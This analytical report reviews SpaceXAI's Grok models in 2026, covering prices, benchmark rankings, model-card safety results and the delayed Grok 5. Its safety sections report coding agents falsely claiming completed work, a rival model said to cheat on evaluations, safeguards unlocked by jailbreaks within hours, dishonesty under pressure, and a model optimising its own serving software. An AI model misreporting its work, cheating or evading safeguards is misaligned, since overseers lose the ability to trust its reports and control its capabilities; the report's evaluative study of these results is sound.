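In September, GPT-6 Astra's average token price was more than five times Grok 4.6's, but Astra could cost less per task for a similar score. At low effort, Astra scored 46 on the Intelligence Index at $0.82 per task, while Grok 4.6 at high effort scored 44 at $1.86. Grok 4.6 at low effort cost $0.48 per task but scored only 35.

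Grok compared better with its rivals on token use and cost in the summer. SpaceXAI reported that Grok 4.5 used 4.2 times fewer output tokens than Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro. Artificial Analysis found a smaller advantage over Claude Sonnet 5 on its wider set of tests, where Grok 4.5 used 27,000 output tokens per task and Sonnet 5 used 44,000. At launch, Grok 4.5 cost $0.31 per task on the version of the index then in use. That was about a fifth of the cost of Sonnet 5 at maximum effort, and Grok 4.5 scored higher.

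Grok 4.6 also did well on long office projects. It finished an AA-Briefcase task in about 53 turns, compared with 103 for Opus 5, and read a quarter as many tokens. At launch, it cost $0.84 per task across the whole index. It costs $4.68 per task on version 5 of the index, mostly because the new tasks are longer, so the difference doesn't show that Grok became more expensive.

Cross argues that Grok 4.7's 19.6% pass rate on legal assignments means paying for about five runs per success. That would be true only if each run had an independent 19.6% chance of passing and the user could recognize a good result. But a model may fail the same difficult assignment every time. Some failed runs may miss only one checklist item, which a lawyer could correct in minutes.

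SpaceXAI advertises Grok 4.7 as "twice as fast, at half the price of comparable models" without saying which models it means. The price claim holds for token prices, at least against Sol. The speed claim looks doubtful for the standard version. SpaceXAI says Grok 4.7 runs at the same speed as Grok 4.6, which produced 55 tokens per second in September, against 54 for GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort. The fast variant may well be twice as fast, but it costs twice as much. By December, Artificial Analysis measured Grok 4.6 at 76 tokens per second, but it still took 12.8 minutes per task, slightly longer than the median of 11.7.

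### Is SpaceXAI third in agentic coding?

In September, Musk ranked SpaceXAI third in agentic coding, where the model plans, edits files and runs tests by itself. Artificial Analysis measures agentic coding with a separate Coding Agent Index. Its *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard* explains that the index tests each model together with a particular coding tool, gives every task three attempts and averages three benchmarks with equal weight. Attempts that pass by cheating score zero.

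In July, Grok 4.5 scored 76 on this index in SpaceXAI's own tool, according to The Decoder. GPT-5.5 also scored 76 in OpenAI's tool, and Fable 5 scored 77 in Anthropic's. Grok 4.5 cost $2.49 per task, compared with $5.07 for GPT-5.5.

Musk's ranking was fair for September if it refers to companies. On DeepSWE, only Anthropic and OpenAI had better listed scores than SpaceXAI. Grok 4.7 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on two other coding tests, but that doesn't show SpaceXAI was second, because the comparison leaves out OpenAI's stronger model, GPT-6 Astra. Among individual models, Grok 4.7 probably ranked lower than third, since Anthropic alone had two that beat it on CursorBench, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1.

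The ranking was out of date by late November. Artificial Analysis found that Gemini 4 Neon performed about as well as Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 as a coding agent. That puts Google ahead of SpaceXAI, which is now fourth at best.

Musk has also promoted Grok 4.6's score on Artificial Analysis's Agentic Index, a broader measure of tool use and multi-step work. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok 4.6 ties Claude Opus 5 atop the Agentic AI benchmark* (2026) reproduces his August post about the two models tying at 59 points. The tie is consistent with Grok 4.6's strong office results, but the index isn't a coding ranking.

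### What users reported

Programmers' early experiences with Grok 4.5 were mostly good. Osmani, a software engineer who writes about AI coding tools, collected several. Matt Holt, who created the web server Caddy, used Grok to build an iPhone app with Apple's development frameworks. Another programmer used it to remove a styling framework from an existing project. Gene Kim, a writer on software development, got noticeably better results on an advanced engineering task, but Grok also hallucinated a few Python errors. These are individual attempts at different tasks, so they show that Grok was useful for real work but not that it was better than its rivals.

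Reviewers of other versions were more reserved. gu-log praised Grok 4.20 for following instructions, rarely making things up and costing less than Grok 4, but did not consider it one of the strongest models. Cross complained that Grok 4.7, which SpaceXAI built for tasks lasting many hours, fails most of the tests designed for such work. It does fail most tasks on CursorBench and Terminal-Bench, but so does GPT-5.6 Sol, and Fable 5.1 passes only slightly more than half of them.

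Many programmers can now compare the models on their own work. Digital Matters reports that Grok 4.7 is on by default for most organizations that use the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. In Microsoft 365 Copilot, the office assistant, an administrator has to enable Grok first.

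## What do the model cards show about dangerous capabilities and safeguards?

With safeguards off, Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 came within four percentage points of the best listed rival on SpaceXAI's main test of hacking ability. With safeguards on, both refused nearly all openly harmful requests. The safeguards are weaker against disguised requests. In an outside test, Grok 4.6 failed to refuse about four in ten biology tasks that hid a hazard.

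Most of the evidence about dangerous capabilities and safeguards comes from model cards. Model cards, also called system cards, are reports in which developers describe what a model can do, what harm it could cause and how they try to prevent it. They are most useful on release day, when customers have to decide how far to trust a model they haven't tested.

### The late card

SpaceXAI issued the Grok 4.5 card on 14 July, six days after releasing the model. Until then, critics had only benchmark scores to judge it by. Park (2026), in *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6*, put the missing card in the headline. The Forkast article contrasted the lack of a card with OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6, which described specific failings, such as the model claiming to have done work it had not. handyai advised against using Grok 4.5 for any regulated work that needs a model card to pass review. Osmani, who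 liked the model, asked SpaceXAI to publish its safeguards.

The most serious complaint was that SpaceXAI may have broken SB 53, a California law that requires AI developers to publish transparency reports with new models. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77* relays this argument from The Midas Project, a watchdog group. It is an advocacy group's reading of the law, not a ruling, but the model card, which came six days later, doesn't fully answer it.

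xAI had a worse gap in safety reporting a year earlier, with Grok 4. *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) describes that gap, and xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August, about six weeks after the launch.

The Grok 4.5 card supplied much of the missing information, with results on hacking, biology, chemistry, jailbreaks, self-harm and honesty. These results take up eight of the revised version's 28 pages. SpaceXAI says the card is mainly meant to detail the model's capabilities.

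### Cyber capability

CyberGym gives an agent known software vulnerabilities and measures how many it can reproduce. SpaceXAI ran it with Grok's safeguards off, because refusals would hide what the model can do. The July scores below come from the revised card of 20 July.

| Model | July card | August card |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 83.8% | — |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.6% | 83.6% |
| Grok 4.6 | — | 79.7% |
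| Grok 4.5 | 80.4% | 79.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.1% | 78.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 73.7% | 81.8% |

Grok 4.5 was close to the best models on this test, and Grok 4.6 was not clearly better. The order in the middle of the table is unreliable because SpaceXAI took rivals' scores from their developers' own reports, and GPT-5.5's score rose 8 points between the two cards without explanation.

Grok 4.6 improved more on other security tests. Its score for exploiting flaws in web applications rose from 35.2% to 39.8%. On an internal test of repairing insecure code without adding new flaws, it rose from 49.4% to 58.7%. SpaceXAI concludes that the gains are mostly defensive. The larger gain in repairing code supports that, but the model also got better at attacking web applications.

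SpaceXAI also says Grok is better suited to finding and fixing flaws than to carrying out complete attacks, but the cards contain little evidence for this. HackerBench, an internal test, includes tasks that chain several hacking skills together, but SpaceXAI publishes only how often models comply or refuse, not how well they perform. SpaceXAI gave unnamed outside evaluators an unrestricted version of Grok 4.6 and says they confirmed the company's findings on cyber capability. The Grok 4.7 launch announcement has no CyberGym score.

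HackerBench provides evidence about the safeguards by mixing legitimate security work with harmful requests and dual-use ones, which could help either an attacker or a defender. Grok 4.5 complied with 7.8% of the harmful and dual-use requests and Grok 4.6 with 6.9%, compared with 22.8% for Opus 4.8, 25.0% for GPT-5.5 and 35.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither Grok model refused any of the legitimate work.

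SpaceXAI wrote HackerBench, so it decided which dual-use requests a model should refuse. A rival's model that is meant to help with some of those requests scores worse because its developer has a different policy. Results depend heavily on which requests are tested. SpaceXAI reported in July that Opus 4.8 refused every CyberGym task with its safeguards on, but the same model complied with more than a fifth of the risky requests on HackerBench.

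### Biology and chemistry

SpaceXAI tests dangerous knowledge in fields such as biology and chemistry with questions that overlap with weapons work, and tests ordinary scientific skill separately. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting laboratory work, Grok 4.5 scored 65.5% and Grok 4.6 scored 67.4%. On multiple-choice tests of sensitive knowledge, Grok 4.6 scored 90.0% in biology and 85.3% in chemistry, both slightly lower than Grok 4.5's scores. On tests of ordinary laboratory skills, Grok 4.6 scored almost 10 points higher than Grok 4.5 on one test and 7 points lower on another, which involves finding the main mistake in a procedure.

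SpaceXAI says Grok 4.6 is below its safety thresholds and would give limited practical help to someone already trained. The thresholds come from a risk framework that xAI (2025) last updated in December, and SpaceXAI doesn't print them beside the results. In a trial by the virology test's makers, expert virologists averaged about 22% on questions in their own specialties. Grok scored much higher, but that doesn't disprove SpaceXAI's conclusion, because a written test can't show whether a model would help someone succeed in a real laboratory. The conclusion still depends heavily on where the company set the thresholds and why.

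With safeguards on, Grok 4.5 refused 97.9% of dangerous biology requests and 96.7% of dangerous chemistry requests in SpaceXAI's internal tests. Grok 4.6 refused all of them. Both models refused 97.9% of radiological and nuclear requests.

LatchBio, a company that makes software for biologists, set a harder test that gave models routine biology tasks and 46 hazardous ones that looked like ordinary research, with the danger hidden in places such as mislabeled files. According to SpaceXAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026), Grok 4.6 refused 59.2% of the hazardous tasks and completed 64.8% of the routine ones. It was the only model to exceed 50% on both.

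LatchBio combines the two rates in a harmonic mean, which is low if either rate is low:

2 × 59.2 × 64.8 ÷ (59.2 + 64.8) ≈ 61.9

The published average is 62.1 because LatchBio weights the results by the number of trials. A model that refused everything or refused nothing would score zero.

Grok's first place on an outside test is a real achievement, but Grok 4.6 still missed about 41% of the hidden hazards. SpaceXAI doesn't say in how many of those cases the model gave useful help. The result shows that a 100% refusal rate on recognizably harmful requests is weak evidence of how the model responds when an adversary hides the purpose of a task.

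### Jailbreaks, self-harm and honesty

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards. The table shows SpaceXAI's results for jailbreaks and several kinds of behavior, and lower is better in every row.

| Test | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance under standard jailbreaks | 0.73% | 0.04% |
| Compliance on StrongREJECT, a public jailbreak test | 1.5% | 3.9% |
| Compliance with harmful requests in general | 1.10% | 0.93% |
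| Compliance with requests that endanger children | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Failures in self-harm conversations | 0.50% | 0.84% |
| Dishonesty under pressure (MASK-Rectified) | 0.67% | 1.90% |
| Sycophancy | 0.01% | 0.04% |

Grok 4.6 improved greatly on SpaceXAI's own collection of jailbreaks but got worse on the public one. SpaceXAI says it treats failures as cases to monitor and patch, so its collection may mostly measure resistance to attacks its engineers have already seen. SpaceXAI also tested long conversations designed to gradually weaken the model's refusals, and reported 1.0% compliance for Grok 4.6 but no figure for Grok 4.5.

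The reported failure rates of zero are hard to interpret without the number of trials. A model that passes all of 100 trials could still have a true failure rate of about 3%, because a model with that rate would pass 100 in a row about 5% of the time. SpaceXAI doesn't say how many child-safety prompts it used.

In the self-harm test, a model fails if it helps with self-harm, refuses without directing the person to support, or misses an implied crisis. IBTimes UK reports that a university test of several chatbots in long conversations with delusional users rated only Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant as both low-risk and high-safety. The test included Grok 4.1 but none of the 2026 versions, and SpaceXAI's cards report no comparable test.

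MASK measures whether a model contradicts its own beliefs when someone pressures it to lie. SpaceXAI uses a version that doesn't count a false statement as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. That is reasonable, since playing a role isn't lying, but the score now depends on what the grader considers obvious. The results also can't be compared with those in xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), which used the original grading.

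Both models almost never showed sycophancy, which here means giving up a correct answer because a user confidently asserts a wrong one. Grok 4.5 did much worse on a test of bias. In 20.4% of cases, it favored one side of a contentious issue or gave an opinion where it should have stayed neutral. SpaceXAI calls that rate "contained" and gives no rival's score for comparison. It left the test out of the Grok 4.6 card.

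### What FalseClaimBench can establish

FalseClaimBench tests whether a coding agent claims to have done work it didn't do, such as editing a file or running a command. SpaceXAI compares the agent's report with the final state of the files. Grok 4.5's reports were fully true 84% of the time, compared with 59% for Opus 4.8 and 38% for GLM 5.2. The first version of the model card also listed GPT-5.5 at 65%.

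This is important to measure because a programmer can deal with an agent that admits it couldn't fix a bug, but may not notice a false report of success until the program fails. Grok had the best score, yet about one in six of its reports was still at least partly false.

An internal test is useful for finding faults and comparing versions of the same model, because the company can repeat it under the same conditions. It is weaker evidence that Grok is more honest than rival models. SpaceXAI hasn't published the tasks, the number of runs or the rules for deciding what counts as a claim. An agent that writes "done" makes fewer checkable claims than one that lists ten changes, so a short reporting style could raise the score. SpaceXAI may also have trained Grok on similar tasks, giving it an advantage over rival models without that training.

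The test would have been most useful for comparing Grok 4.5 with Grok 4.6, but SpaceXAI left the test out of the August card. Readers therefore cannot tell whether this kind of honesty declined along with the MASK result.

The newsletter handyai cited a 54% hallucination rate for Grok 4.5 on an outside test of unanswerable questions, compared with 0.98% on SpaceXAI's own factuality test. Both figures can be right, because the tests use different kinds of questions. The newsletter also warned against using Grok 4.5 near live financial or customer systems, because it broke guardrails more often than the models it was compared with.

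### How SpaceXAI corrected the cards

SpaceXAI revised the Grok 4.5 model card after six days without listing the changes. The original card ranked Grok 4.5 first on CyberGym, ahead of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 scored 0.0% because it refused the tasks, so the card compared Grok without safeguards to Opus with them. In the revised card, SpaceXAI used scores measured without safeguards where it could find them and added two stronger models, which moved Grok to third.

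The revision also introduced the apparent copying error described earlier, since the original card had plausible scores on DeepSearchQA, the research test. SpaceXAI first wrote that it ran the multiple-choice tests of dangerous knowledge with safeguards on, then changed this to safeguards off, but the scores are identical in both versions. If the first description was right, refusals may have made the scores understate Grok's knowledge.

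SpaceXAI handled the Grok 4.6 card better. It revised the card on 17 August, five days after release, and included a change log listing corrections to results on HackerBench, self-harm, MASK and "LAB". "LAB" is probably the legal test, which the card abbreviates that way, though a biology test has a similar name. The log doesn't give the old numbers, so readers can't tell whether the corrections made Grok look safer or less safe. By contrast, the change log in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 gives both the old and new values, even for a change from 70.7% to 70.6%.

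### Grok 4.7 and SpaceXAI's view of safeguards

SpaceXAI trains Grok to refuse harmful requests, gives it standing instructions, filters some requests before they reach the model, and monitors use for patterns of abuse. For Grok 4.6, SpaceXAI says these filters run only "on some deployment surfaces", so protection can depend on where someone uses the model.

SpaceXAI says Grok 4.7 has "an entirely new safeguard stack", but its launch announcement doesn't explain what changed. SpaceXAI reports that Grok 4.7 let through 3.3% of risky dual-use prompts on HackerBench, about half of Grok 4.6's rate, though on a newer version of the test. On LatchBio's benchmark, Grok 4.7 scored 62.4%. If this is the same measure as before, the new safeguards improved the result by only 0.3 points, which is negligible because a single hazardous task changes the refusal rate by about 2 points. SpaceXAI has also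 started giving security partners invite-only access to the model's attack skills for defensive research.

The company says its safeguards should be "high-precision and non-intrusive" and that it doesn't restrict any legitimate use. It also promises, "We never silently downgrade intelligence or fall back to other models." This looks like a reference to Anthropic, whose Fable 5 scores are labeled "with fallback" in the same cards.

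SpaceXAI rates the danger of refusing legitimate biology work as "equally serious" to the danger of helping with misuse. It argues that a model that blocks routine work can slow down doctors and the people who monitor outbreaks. That harm is real, but a scientist who gets a refusal can usually rephrase the request or use another tool, whereas a successful biological attack can't be undone.

### How the disclosure compares with Anthropic's and OpenAI's

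Anthropic published the card for Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April, the day of the model's release. The card runs to 232 pages and covers alignment testing as well as capabilities and misuse, according to All Things How's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*. It is longer than SpaceXAI's cards, and the extra pages cover subjects that those cards barely touch. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic also published a separate report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

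SpaceXAI's earlier cards were broader in some ways. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (April 2026) assesses loss of control and harmful manipulation. The Grok 4.5 card has no section on either, although its honesty tests are relevant to loss of control. The Grok 4.1 card included tests of agent misuse and of prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a web page or file take over an agent. The Grok 4.5 card includes neither, although SpaceXAI sells the model mainly as an agent.

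OpenAI assigns its models named risk levels and attaches safeguards to each level. Its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) treats that model as "High" capability in biology but not in AI self-improvement. Its *GPT-5.5 Instant* applies the High level in both cybersecurity and biology. SpaceXAI does not assign Grok a named risk level for cybersecurity, even though Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.5 had similar CyberGym scores in August.

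Tom's Guide's *Anthropic just released Opus 4.7* reports that Anthropic experimented with reducing Opus 4.7's offensive hacking skills during training and automatically blocks high-risk requests. SpaceXAI describes only controls on how people use Grok's skills, not attempts to limit the skills themselves.

Outsiders have also tested the rivals' models more thoroughly. The Center for AI Safety reports that the UK AI Security Institute found ways to unlock GPT-5.6's hacking abilities "within hours". OpenAI says it addressed this before the public release. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, said GPT-5.6 Sol cheats more than any other public model it had assessed. Findings like these make OpenAI's model look worse than Grok partly because outsiders looked harder for problems and published what they found. SpaceXAI thanks 14 evaluation partners in the Grok 4.6 card, and none is a government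 institute, though its unnamed cyber evaluators could include one.

OpenAI treats AI that speeds up AI development as a risk category, while SpaceXAI presents it as a selling point in the Grok 4.6 card. An early version of the model spent five hours speeding up the software that runs it and tried 297 changes. The Grok chatbot now uses three of them, which make it 1.5% faster at writing text and 3.1% faster at reading it. The gain is small, but SpaceXAI sets no limit in the card on how far such work should go without further safeguards.

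## Why was Grok 5 delayed, and why has Grok not taken the lead?

SpaceXAI had not released Grok 5 by 7 December 2026, more than eight months after its original target. Inefficient training software is the best-supported reason for the delay, and weak training data probably also helped keep Grok behind its rivals. Late hardware may have contributed to the first missed deadline. SpaceX's leases to other AI companies began too late to cause that miss, but they may have slowed the work since.

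### Grok 5's changing schedule

Musk described Grok 5 at the Baron investment conference on 14 November 2025. 新智元's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), a Chinese article on the model's history, reports that he gave its size as 6 trillion parameters, twice the size of the base model behind Grok 3 and Grok 4. He said it would handle text, images, video and audio, follow live video and build its own tools. He gave it about a 10% chance of achieving artificial general intelligence (AGI), or roughly human-level ability across all intellectual work, and promised that it would be the smartest AI in the world by a wide margin on every measure.

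At the end of 2025, Grok 5 was planned for release in the first quarter of 2026, but it did not come out that quarter. In April the Grok chatbot was running on a model with only about 0.5T parameters. On 8 April Musk listed a 6T and a 10T model among the seven in training at Colossus 2, but did not say which would become Grok 5. SpaceX confirmed in its May prospectus, which Willison quotes, that Grok 5 was in training at the site.

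Musk set a new deadline on SpaceX's 4 August earnings call, saying that Grok 5 "should be out before the end of this year" (SpaceX, 2026). He also said that SpaceX would train it on all the data the company had produced in a quarter of a century, which he thought would make Grok "by far the best engineer".

Rivals can't buy that data, and records of real engineering work could be as useful for designing hardware as Cursor's records are for programming. But US export rules restrict sharing rocket technology with foreigners, so SpaceXAI may have to keep some of the data out of a public model. It is also unclear how the plan affected the run already under way. Engineers could add the data in a supplementary stage, as they did with Cursor's data for Grok 4.5, but including it from the start would mean restarting pretraining.

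In September, a user on X asked Musk how close Grok 4.8 was to AGI. He replied that Grok 5 would be AGI, according to IT之家's *马斯克放话：Grok 4.9或能与Astra/Fable同级、Grok 5有望实现AGI* (2026). He had earlier put the chance at one in ten, and nobody had published a test result for Grok 5 since then.

On 10 November Musk said Grok 4.8 would not be as good as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026) reports that he expected Grok 5 to overtake Opus 5.5 within months, and 新智元 gives his estimate as perhaps two or three months. That would be between 10 January and 10 February 2027, so he had in effect already pushed back his year-end deadline.

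### What happened to the 6T and 10T models?

Neither Musk nor SpaceXAI is known to have said that either model finished pretraining. In April, Musk estimated that pretraining the 10T model would take about two months, so it would have finished around June. He announced when the 1.5T base of Grok 4.5 finished pretraining, and did the same for Grok 4.8, so his silence about the two larger models suggests that their runs did not go as planned. The base models that SpaceXAI has finished have grown much more gradually, from 1.5T to 2.1T to a reported 2.5T.

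The software rewrite may explain the silence. In early December, Musk said the rewrite had taken six to eight months, according to 新智元. Grok 4.8 was using a new C++ system by mid-September and new RL software by November. The rewrite would therefore have started between January and May, depending on which date marks its end, so the runs on Musk's April list almost certainly began on the old software.

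SpaceXAI could have moved a half-trained model to the new system, because a model's parameters are numbers that other software can load. Or it could have abandoned the early runs and started again with better data and faster code. A restart would best explain why a model in training in May had no release date in December, but there is no direct evidence that one happened.

### Did the computers arrive too late?

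In January, Colossus 2 had about a quarter of the gigawatt Musk claimed, and xAI was still aiming to release Grok 5 by the end of March.

By a rough calculation, even this smaller site could have pretrained a 6T model. With a tenth of the parameters active and 20 trillion tokens of training data, pretraining takes 7.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The 110,000 GB200s at Colossus 2 in January could have done that in about four weeks, even at the 11% utilization reported in xAI's leaked memo. Three times as many tokens would have taken 12 weeks, which would not have left time for fine-tuning and RL before April. Both estimates assume that xAI used the whole cluster to train one model.

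The shortage could explain why Grok 5 missed the first quarter if xAI wanted a very long training run or needed the chips for experiments. It is a poor explanation for the delay after June, because by then the site had about four times as many chips.

Hardware does more to explain why Grok has not taken the lead than why Grok 5 was delayed. At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both had far more computing power than xAI, so they could run more experiments while their main models trained.

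### Did leasing or too many projects hold Grok back?

xAI signed its first big lease with Anthropic in May, after Grok 5 had missed its target. Leasing can therefore only have affected the later delay.

The later effect could be large. In August, Musk guessed that "maybe 10%" of SpaceX's 2027 capacity would go to training Grok. SpaceX expected to have just over 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026. A tenth of that is about 200 megawatts, roughly what the first 110,000 processors at Colossus 2 draw. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about half of its computing for research in 2025, although that includes experiments that Musk may not have been counting.

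SpaceX also said on the August call that it had signed another $6.7 billion of computing contracts since the start of July, covering six months of use beginning in October. At the price Google pays, that would rent about 130,000 processors, or fewer if the customer paid more for a short lease. SpaceX did not name the customer or the site. If the processors came from the existing stock at Colossus 2, SpaceXAI and Cursor may have had about 170,000 left in the autumn instead of the roughly 300,000 estimated earlier.

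However, SpaceX may have leased out chips because it couldn't use them well. Its chief financial officer, Bret Johnsen, said the new deals "monetized available compute capacity". A lab running at 11% utilization gains more from better software than from more processors. Leasing also pays for expansion. Johnsen said SpaceX was recovering the cost of new computing equipment in less than a year. Gerut reports that by the third quarter, the AI business had overtaken Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, in revenue.

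Running seven models at once was a more obvious cause of delay. Under the same assumptions as before, a 10T model with an equal share of the site in April would need about 160 days of pretraining at 11% utilization, which would last until mid-September. At 35% utilization, it would need about 50 days, close to Musk's estimate of two months.

Training so many models may have been a reasonable choice for SpaceXAI. Smaller models are a cheap way to test data and settings before a very expensive run, and one of the 1.5T models almost certainly became Grok 4.5, the company's biggest advance of the year. SpaceXAI seems to have chosen to release a series of medium-sized models instead of waiting for a giant one. That kept Grok competitive during the summer but took engineers and processors away from Grok 5.

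### Software, people and data

The software rewrite is a plausible cause of Grok 5's delay, because the time estimates above depend heavily on how well the software uses the chips and because Musk has blamed the rewrite for part of Grok 4.8's delay. According to 新智元, engineers who had written software for Starlink and the Starship rocket joined the project.

This explanation is incomplete. Musk was talking about Grok 4.8, not Grok 5, and SpaceXAI released three models in the summer during the rewrite. The old tools also cannot be the whole problem, because Google trains Gemini with JAX, the library SpaceXAI replaced, although Google runs it on its own chips. SpaceXAI's difficulties may have come more from how it used JAX on a huge cluster of Nvidia processors.

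Staff losses may have caused some of the software trouble. Co-founders were leaving xAI in early 2026, while the company was missing its Grok 5 target and Musk was rebuilding the company. When the people who understand a training system leave, their successors may find it easier to write a new one than to repair the old one. xAI also brought in rocket and satellite engineers, which is consistent with this explanation, but Musk may simply have trusted them more.

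However, Grok improved fastest after the departures. Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 came out in July and August, and the Cursor deal brought in people who had trained coding models. The losses may still have hurt Grok 5 more than the smaller models, because few people have trained a model with trillions of parameters. No public evidence connects any particular departure to the delay.

There is better evidence that data and training methods held Grok back, and much of it comes from Musk. He said the data for the 0.5T model used in the spring had serious problems with quality, coverage and proportion. SpaceXAI later made extensive changes to Grok 4.8's fine-tuning examples. Reports also linked Grok 4.7's delay to an RL penalty that taught the model to give up too soon. Musk said in September that its handling of inputs other than text still needed fixing.

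Musk has also praised Anthropic's work, telling investors in August that Claude 4.5 had been "a shock to the system". The small Qwen 3.8 27B came close to Grok 4.5 on the Intelligence Index, which is further evidence that size isn't Grok's main problem.

Outsiders can't tell how much of the rivals' lead comes from their methods and how much from their larger supply of computing, because more computing lets a lab test more methods. SpaceXAI's data isn't worse for every purpose, since Grok led its listed rivals on legal work all summer.

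### SpaceXAI's case for catching up

SpaceXAI can reasonably argue that it has done a lot in a short time. In late September, 凤凰网 reported Musk as saying that his AI program was three years old, compared with six years for Anthropic and ten for OpenAI. He expected to match both companies within two or three months and to lead in about six months if the "second derivative" stayed strong (that is, if Grok's progress kept accelerating).

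Grok rose 19 points on the Intelligence Index between versions 4.3 and 4.6, and in August it briefly matched OpenAI's best released model at a lower price per token. SpaceX told investors that token usage of its models tripled after Grok 4.5 came out.

Money is another advantage. SpaceX had $100 billion in cash and securities at the end of June and spent $15.8 billion on AI equipment in the second quarter. Tunguz (2026), an investor who writes about technology companies, lists among SpaceX's strengths its data centers, its access to cheap capital and the millions of developers who use Cursor. He asks whether that capital will last long enough for the AI business to catch up.

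The index scores don't show the acceleration that Musk's forecast depends on. Grok gained 14 points in the 12 weeks between the Grok 4.3 beta and Grok 4.5, slightly over one point a week, and then 5 points in the five weeks before Grok 4.6, or one point a week. Index points aren't an exact measure of ability, but these figures suggest steady progress at best. After Grok 4.7 came out on 21 September, SpaceXAI released no new flagship for at least 11 weeks, and Grok fell further behind.

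The company's youth also only partly explains why Grok has not taken the lead. A young lab has less experience and less user data, but it can hire experienced people and copy published methods. Moonshot AI was founded in 2023 too, and its Kimi K3 scored only slightly below Grok 4.6 in August.

### How good are Musk's forecasts?

The table compares what happened with Musk's forecasts and with one release target reported by Tech Times' *Musk's Big AI Week* (2026). Dates are in 2026 unless stated otherwise.

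| When | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Grok 5 in the first quarter | unreleased on 7 December |
| Late May | 1.5T model out in two to three weeks | released as Grok 4.5 after about six weeks |
| 9 June | the same model out in mid-June | 8 July |
| 28 June | a new model trained from scratch every month | by early December, only Grok 4.5 and 4.7 had come out with new bases |
| 4 August | Grok 4.6 the following week | correct, 12 August |
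| 4 August | Grok 4.7 in three or four weeks | seven weeks |
| Early September | Grok 4.7 to surpass all existing models | behind Anthropic's best on most coding tests |
| 14 September | Grok 4.8 to finish training that week and begin RL | reported in RL on 10 November |
| Late September | level with Anthropic and OpenAI in two to three months | not achieved by early December; window closes in late December |
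| Late September | in the lead in about six months | due in late March 2027 |

Musk is much more accurate about models that already exist. According to IANS, he said in June that Grok 4.5 was close to Claude Opus and might exceed it. At the July launch, he called it "roughly comparable" to Opus 4.7 but much faster, according to The Information. 钛媒体's *Grok 4.5和Claude 4.8，在我电脑里“打”起来了* reported a claim that it was close to Opus 4.8. Both descriptions were fair, since in SpaceXAI's own results Grok 4.5 was about level with Opus 4.8.

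IT之家 reported that a week before Grok 4.7 came out, Musk dropped his claim that it would beat everything and compared it to Opus 5 instead. Grok 4.7 then finished only slightly behind Opus 5 on the coding test DeepSWE. Musk's November comment that Grok 4.8 is not as good as Opus 5.5 is therefore credible, especially since it goes against his own interests.

His forecasts for unfinished models are less reliable. Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.7 both took about twice as long as he predicted, or slightly more. He gave two or three months for Grok 5, so a similar delay would put its release between March and May 2027. That estimate is uncertain because it rests on only two cases, and Grok 5 has already been delayed by far more than either of those models.

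SpaceX's other executives tend to be more careful than Musk. The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* describes an August earnings call on which he made huge claims and they toned them down.

The September forecast that Grok would take the lead within about six months requires an even bigger change. Musk said that month that Grok 4.9 might match GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable, and that Grok 5 might surpass every model then available. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic has released Fable 5.2, so Grok 5 could beat every model from September 2026 and still trail the best ones when it is released.

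### What would a 6T or 10T model reveal about scale?

Many people will treat Grok 5 as a test of scaling laws, the patterns by which a model's prediction error falls as its size, data and computation grow. Each increase usually helps less than the one before. Suppose every doubling of size removes 10% of the remaining avoidable error. Going from Grok 4.8's 2.5T parameters to 10T takes two doublings and would leave 81% of that error (0.9 × 0.9). Two more doublings, to 40T parameters, would leave 66%.

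Grok 5's benchmark scores could not show whether the true figure is 10%, because SpaceXAI is also changing many other things. If the model is excellent at engineering, that could be due to the SpaceX data, and if it finishes more long tasks, that could be due to a longer RL stage. Training on video and audio could improve some skills while leaving less capacity for others.

The parameter count could also be misleading. A 6T mixture-of-experts model that uses 100 billion parameters per token can store more information than a 1.5T model that uses the same number per token, but it does about the same amount of arithmetic for each token. 新智元 notes that SpaceXAI has not published Grok 5's final size, active parameters or training computation.

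新智元 also describes an alternative to larger models. GLM-5.4, which the Chinese company Zhipu released in early December with 750 billion parameters, passes text through some of its layers repeatedly. This adds computation without adding parameters, and the model reportedly performs like models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters. xAI may also have replaced a larger model with smaller ones. If Grok 4 had about 3 trillion parameters, as Musk's November 2025 comparison implies, the models that followed it were a sixth of that size.

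A disappointing Grok 5 would be particularly hard to interpret. Its size might have brought little benefit, or the engineers might have trained it on too little data or made a mistake like the length penalty in Grok 4.7. A very strong Grok 5 would at least show that SpaceXAI can train a useful model of that size, even if the reason for its strength remained unclear.

Comparing the models on Musk's April list could show the value of size much better than Grok 5's place on a leaderboard. xAI was training 1T, 1.5T, 6T and 10T models at the same site in the same months. If the engineers gave them the same data and kept the same share of parameters active, they could compare the base models' prediction errors before any RL. SpaceXAI may already have some of those results, and publishing them would help other researchers judge how much size matters.
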